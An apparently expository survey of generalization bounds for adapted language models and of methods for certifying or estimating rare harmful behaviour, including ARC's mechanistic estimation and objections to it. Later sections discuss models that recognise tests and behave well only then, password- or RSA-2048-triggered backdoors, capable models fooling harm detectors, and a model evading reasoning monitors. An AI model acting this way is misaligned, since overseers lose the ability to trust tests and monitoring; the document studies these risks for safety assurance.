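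Five safety models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights were adapted to judge whether a response is safe. On BeaverTails, which has 300,567 training examples, the certified error was between 16.9% and 22.6%, at most 1.8 points above the test error. On Egida, which has only 792 examples, the certified error was between 36.0% and 39.5%, while the test error was between 14.3% and 20.4%. Standard LoRA adapters, whose descriptions took 0.8 to 28 million bits on BeaverTails, had vacuous bounds on every dataset. The length of the adapter's description affected the bound more than the size of the base model did.

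These certificates assume that the base model is independent of the certification examples, which is false if it saw them during its own training. Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of this having happened. Setting aside about 10% of the examples as held-out data gave tighter bounds than the certificates on the two smallest datasets.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models that learn by producing answers for a program to check. They first trained a large adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and then trained a TinyLoRA student to imitate the result. The bound charges nothing for the large adapter, because it depends only on the final network. The student has 3,984 trainable numbers, rounded to five levels. With C bits for the student and m training prompts,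 its true accuracy is below its measured accuracy by at most

√[ln(3/δ)/(2m₀)] + (1 + 1/√k) · √([C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)]/(2m))

Here m₀ = 4,096 is the number of prompts used to measure accuracy and k = 64 is the number of answers per prompt. The first term covers the sampling of prompts and comes to 2.2 points. The table shows the formula's results for the published code lengths with δ = 0.05.

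| Task | Training prompts | Code length | Margin | Margin with a fixed-length code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points | 13.0 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points | 12.5 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points | 13.2 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points | 6.8 points |

Even after subtracting the margin, the certified accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The last column is more useful for future runs, because a code that uses three bits for every number always takes 12,036 bits. A developer therefore knows the margin before training and only has to measure the new student's accuracy. The 2.2-point sampling term holds for one network at a time, so certifying many students would require dividing its share of δ among them. Zhu and colleagues used public problem collections,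 so they too have to assume that the base model was not trained on those problems.

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) encodes the adaptation process instead of the adapter. The method proposes random changes to a model, compares the versions on the whole training set and keeps only the outcome of each comparison. If each comparison has two possible outcomes, 150 steps produce 150 bits, which determine the final model when combined with the seed. On GSM8K, a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems, the bound limits the gap to 8.5 points with 95% confidence. Over five runs, the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 80.0% to an average of 82.9%. This improvement is smaller than 8.5 points, so the bound cannot confirm that the adapted model is better than the original.

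The formula assumes a fixed seed. Making it hold for all 64-bit seeds at once raises the limit from 8.5 to 10.1 points. The 64 bits needed to specify the seed add little to a code of 100,000 bits, but more than 40% to a code of 150 bits.

A prompt can also adapt a model without changing its weights. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that makes Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. They measured a prompt's complexity by how improbable it was under a prior, which was a language model conditioned on some introductory text. With a handwritten introduction, the search produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2% and an error bound of 46.8%. A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt with a lower training error, but its bound was vacuous.

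In one experiment by Madras and colleagues, an earlier run helps to describe a later one. They took four prompts from a previous search and optimised the introductory text to make those prompts more probable. A new search with this introduction gave a bound of 58.7%, assuming 160 examples for every prompt. This was better than the 73.4% with no introduction, but worse than the 46.8% with the handwritten one. They do not say whether the earlier search used separate examples. If it used the same ones, the 58.7% is not a valid bound.

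### The missing measurement

All these adapted models share a base, so they are close to it by construction. Nobody appears to have published the code length of one independently trained network given another. Yang and colleagues come close in theory by proving that prequential regret limits a network's description length relative to the distribution of networks that the same training algorithm would produce on the same inputs. But that distribution covers other possible labels as well as other seeds, and nobody can write it down and use it as a code.

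A direct experiment could use small image classifiers and proceed as follows:

1. Split the data into parts A and B. Train the reference on A, and the second network on both parts from different initial weights.
2. Match the neurons of the two networks, and count the bits for the reordering.
3. Add as much noise to the second network's weights as its accuracy tolerates, and count the bits needed to describe the noisy network given the reference.
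4. Repeat the count without a reference, with an unmatched reference, and with one trained on random labels.

For the third step, Havasi and Peharz (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, provide a suitable code, which applies the idea of relative entropy coding to a random draw of the weights. Let s be the width of the noise and d the typical difference between matched weights. If the sender's and the receiver's distributions are both normal and the receiver's has the best width, the cost is about

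½ log₂(1 + d²/s²) bits per weight

If the two networks lie in the same basin, the developer could also deploy their average. This halves d, which saves about one bit per weight when d is much larger than s.

Comparing weights could miss similarities in behaviour. An alternative is to use requential coding, starting the student from the reference network instead of from random weights and training it to imitate the second network. The message length then depends on how much the two networks' predictions differ, and the method doesn't require matching their neurons.

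Several reference networks might work better than one. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) reorders the neurons of many trained networks to match a reference and then trains a generative model on their weights. Such a model could serve as the prior for the next run, provided none of the networks it was trained on had seen part B.

The experiment should report the ratio of the conditional code length to the full code length. If the data are split evenly, the reference improves the bound when this ratio is below one half. The experiment should keep one reference and train at least 59 new networks, because a single pair would not show how often the ratio falls below one half. Wilks' formula gives 59 as the minimum number of runs for a limit that covers 95% of future runs with 95% confidence.

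## What do these guarantees say about rare or harmful behaviour?

Risk is an average over inputs, and the usual loss counts every error the same. A language model with a certified error of 1% could therefore give dangerous advice to one request in a thousand, which is 10,000 dangerous answers a day at ten million daily requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities as low as one in a billion, because heavy use makes even these almost certain to happen eventually.

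### How many examples a rare failure takes

To bound harm directly, a developer can choose a loss that is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. A model that makes many ordinary mistakes may still give no harmful responses on its n training examples, and the Occam bound is much tighter when the training loss is zero. As in the proof for random networks that fit their data, a network with risk above ε gets through all n examples without a failure with probability less than e^(−εn). Setting this equal to the network's allowance, δ · 2^(−L(w)), and solving for ε gives the new bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network with zero training loss satisfies

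R(w) ≤ [L(w) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / n

This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the general bound shrinks only as 1/√n. For a network with a million-bit description and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 693,000. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million then takes about 7 × 10¹¹ examples, compared with 3.5 × 10¹⁷ for the general bound, and a person or program has to judge the network's response to each one.

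Shorter codes reduce the number of examples needed. An 80-bit adapter, like the smallest ones for the safety judges, would need 58 million. If the developer settles on the network before drawing the examples, the network needs no description, and three million tests without a failure are enough.

### Inputs that become more common after training

These figures assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose instead that each input z is at most W times as likely in deployment as in training. Then

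R_dep(w) = Σ P_dep(z) · ℓ(w, z) ≤ W · Σ P_train(z) · ℓ(w, z) = W · R(w)

With W = 100, a certified failure rate of one in a million becomes one in ten thousand. The risk rises by the full factor W only if the inputs on which the network fails become W times as common, which is what people who write jailbreaks try to bring about.

W can be very large for text. If each word of a 100-word prompt can be up to 10% more likely in deployment than in training, given the words before it, W can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800. If some deployment inputs never occur under the training distribution, W has no finite value. The network could fail on all of those inputs without raising R(w), so the bound doesn't limit those failures. A developer who knows that such inputs make up at most a fraction q of deployment can still use the bound W · R(w) + q, but a q of 0.1% makes this bound at least a thousand times larger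 than one in a million.

The same calculation applies to a small group of inputs within the original distribution. If one request in 10,000 is about poisons, the error rate on those requests can be up to 10,000 times the average. So even with an average error of 1%, the model could get every one of them wrong.

### Harm detectors and models that recognise tests

The loss also has to measure the harm. In Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the judge is a "catastrophe detector", a program that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. A more capable model might fool it. A bound computed with the detector's verdicts limits only the harm that the detector catches:

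P(harm) ≤ P(detector reports harm) + P(harm that the detector misses)

More examples judged by the same detector reduce the uncertainty about the first term but give no information about the second.

Another assumption is that a model behaves in deployment as it does in tests. A network responds to identical inputs in the same way, apart from deliberate randomness, but test inputs often contain signs that they are artificial. A model that recognises these signs may behave well only when they are present. Tests and deployment then have few or no inputs in common, so there may be no finite W.

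OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI lists Astra's awareness of evaluations as a limitation of its alignment results, and cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. According to the news site Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that, because of this awareness, low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

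Even without this problem, 54,000 tasks would be too few to rule out very rare failures. If they were a random sample of deployment and none had led to a flag, the developer could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about one in 18,000. Training more networks does not solve the problem of test recognition. If the networks from 59 runs all recognise the tests and pass, the developer learns only how networks from future runs will probably behave in tests.

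### Estimating a rate without waiting for failures

Some methods sample rare events more efficiently by dividing them into likelier stages. A one-in-a-million failure might be the last of six stages, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has occurred. A few thousand samples per stage could then replace many millions. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses learned representations to score how close a case is to failure, and derives an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with high probability even if the search stops early. Staged sampling requires near misses, which may not exist if a model behaves perfectly until it receives a secret password.

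The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's structure. Suppose an analysis shows that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million samples in total.

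ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that structure is always at least as useful as sampling. For every architecture M, it posits an estimator G. For any weights θ, there should be an explanation π, with a length at most proportional to that of θ, that lets G match N random samples in about the time it takes to run the network N times:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/N) · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

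G has to average the output over x, the random part of the input. The other part, c, acts as a random question about the network, because without c, π could simply contain the answer.

G must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that G may not assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs and returns 1 on all hundred inputs that G tries, but the only available explanation suggests an average of 0. G should then estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampling method would estimate it as 1. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and G needs that explanation to give the right answer.

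Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. With a failure rate of one in a million and N = 10,000, the inequality allows a typical error of √(10⁻⁶/10⁴) = 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate itself. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured networks. For example, if an explanation shows that only 10 of a circuit's 100 input bits matter, G can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average. By comparison, 1,024 random samples would leave a typical error of 1.6 percentage points for a circuit that returns 1 about half the time.

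### Results for wide random networks

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC showed that a mechanistic method can beat sampling on networks with random weights (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Their algorithm uses a single network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

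The algorithm passes summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from one. For example, if the input to a neuron is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average output after a ReLU is σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ. This follows from a formula, without running the neuron on any input. For a whole network, the algorithm tracks cumulants only up to some order K, which introduces a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

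For a fixed number of layers, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that the best version of their method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error, but the experiments mostly used ReLUs. At width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, its most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method was often slower because the researchers had not optimised the code.

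The advantage was greater for rare events. In a network with four hidden layers, the researchers replaced the last ReLUs with a threshold that a neuron rarely crosses. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It beat sampling and three other methods down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

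ARC's theorem limits the error only on average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network can be wrong without any warning. A compact proof, by contrast, gives a valid bound for every network. ARC's weaker guarantee lets its method avoid the worst-case assumptions that make unexplained errors compound from layer to layer.

### Why the training run becomes part of the explanation

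The cumulant method drops most high-order departures from a normal distribution, but some of these can matter in a trained network, whose weights are far from random. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan for trained networks to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. For the inductive step, a second algorithm would follow training and update the explanation after every change to the weights, recording which departures the estimator must track.

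Cryptography gives one reason for following training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that a network's weights might hide an algorithm in the same way. Ordinary training may never produce such weights, but a method meant to catch deceptive models cannot rely on that. An observer who saw the structure form during training could record it before it became unreadable.

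ARC has a "train and explain" version of its principle. A training algorithm turns a seed s into weights, and an explaining algorithm uses the same seed to produce an explanation π in a similar amount of time. If the two took equally long, running both would take twice as long as training alone. The explaining algorithm would apply to every seed, but each run would need its own explanation. An outside evaluator who received only the finished weights could not use the algorithm, because it needs the seed.

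This version limits the squared error only on average over seeds. In the example with a failure rate of one in a million, the average squared error could be as large as 10⁻¹⁰. If one run in a thousand accounted for all of it, the estimate for that run could be wrong by about 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 300 times the failure rate. A rare seed that produces a dangerous network could be such a run.

The explanation may be a kind of compression. AlphaZero learned board games without a dataset, so a short program and a seed are enough to recreate it, much as a seed and a record of training recreate a requential student. But recreating it this way means repeating the training. ARC suggests that a useful explanation might combine the short program with longer ones that run faster, but says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

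### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the approach will become useful. One objection in Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) is that some of the necessary information is in the data, not the network. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that all three occur together is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. Studying the network cannot show which figure is right.

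ARC's answer at the time was that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself "knows" about such correlations. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what this meant and still could not explain it. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC described a clearer division, in which everything a network computes should have an explanation, while facts about the outside world come from data. For example, ARC should be able to predict, more accurately than by playing out games, how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. Facts about the data should be as simple as possible, so that "the model always behaves nicely" could not count as one.

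*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a reason to treat a network differently from the world's data, which, unlike the network, cannot have been shaped by training to look good to the developers. This is a reasonable defence against deception, but it does not make rare combinations in the data easier to measure. With 10,000 prompts, a probability estimate near 10⁻¹¹ would still depend on an assumption about how the properties are related.

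Matolcsi also considers a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Any distribution of test inputs that developers build beforehand would give those factors almost no probability. Even a perfect estimate of the model's chance of misbehaving would therefore be tiny, and training to reduce that estimate would hardly change the model. In an earlier reply, ARC counted small estimates being "lost in the noise" among the most serious objections. According to Matolcsi, ARC believes this case needs a more sophisticated method but has not proposed one.

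Matolcsi's greatest worry is that accurate estimates may be impossible for real models. One test question is how likely ChatGPT is, given ten random words, to write at least 100 words ending with a threat to kill the user. There are too many unlikely ways to reach such an ending, and if the model can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds there. Matolcsi noted that ARC's early method did worse than importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to cause a failure. The 2026 results are much better, but only for random networks.

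*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and the second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Christiano thinks the first is very likely to be true and the second is less likely than not. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks.

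A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that no explanation of a model's computation can determine what counts as harm, because that depends on people's intentions and circumstances. In reply to a related question, Christiano said ARC is starting with precisely defined quantities and has only an incomplete idea of how to go beyond them.

### Using a process guarantee in a safety argument

Developers currently summarise much of this evidence in words. In a 2026 system card for two Claude models, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A guarantee about a training procedure could put a number on how often the procedure produces a bad network, which is one part of such an assessment.

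The share of training runs that produce bad networks affects how far a developer can trust a passed test. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten bad networks and never rejects a good one. If half of all runs are bad, about 9% of the networks that pass are bad. If a run-level claim limits bad runs to at most 2%, that figure falls to at most about 0.2%. Safety-relevant behaviour varies with the seed, so the developer cannot work out the share of bad runs from a single run.

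The run-level claim cannot replace the test. Even if only 2% of runs are bad, a company that retrains every week and deploys each network untested would have up to a 65% chance of deploying at least one bad network in a year. Testing each network first would lower that chance to about 10%. But if the bad networks can detect tests, the test may miss all of them, which would bring the chance back up to 65%. A reliable estimate from a network's structure would be most valuable here, because it would not depend on how the network behaves during a test.

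A guarantee computed before deployment also cannot show which inputs people will send, so developers need monitoring to learn this. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run it with tools. In adversarial tests, however, the model could sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning.
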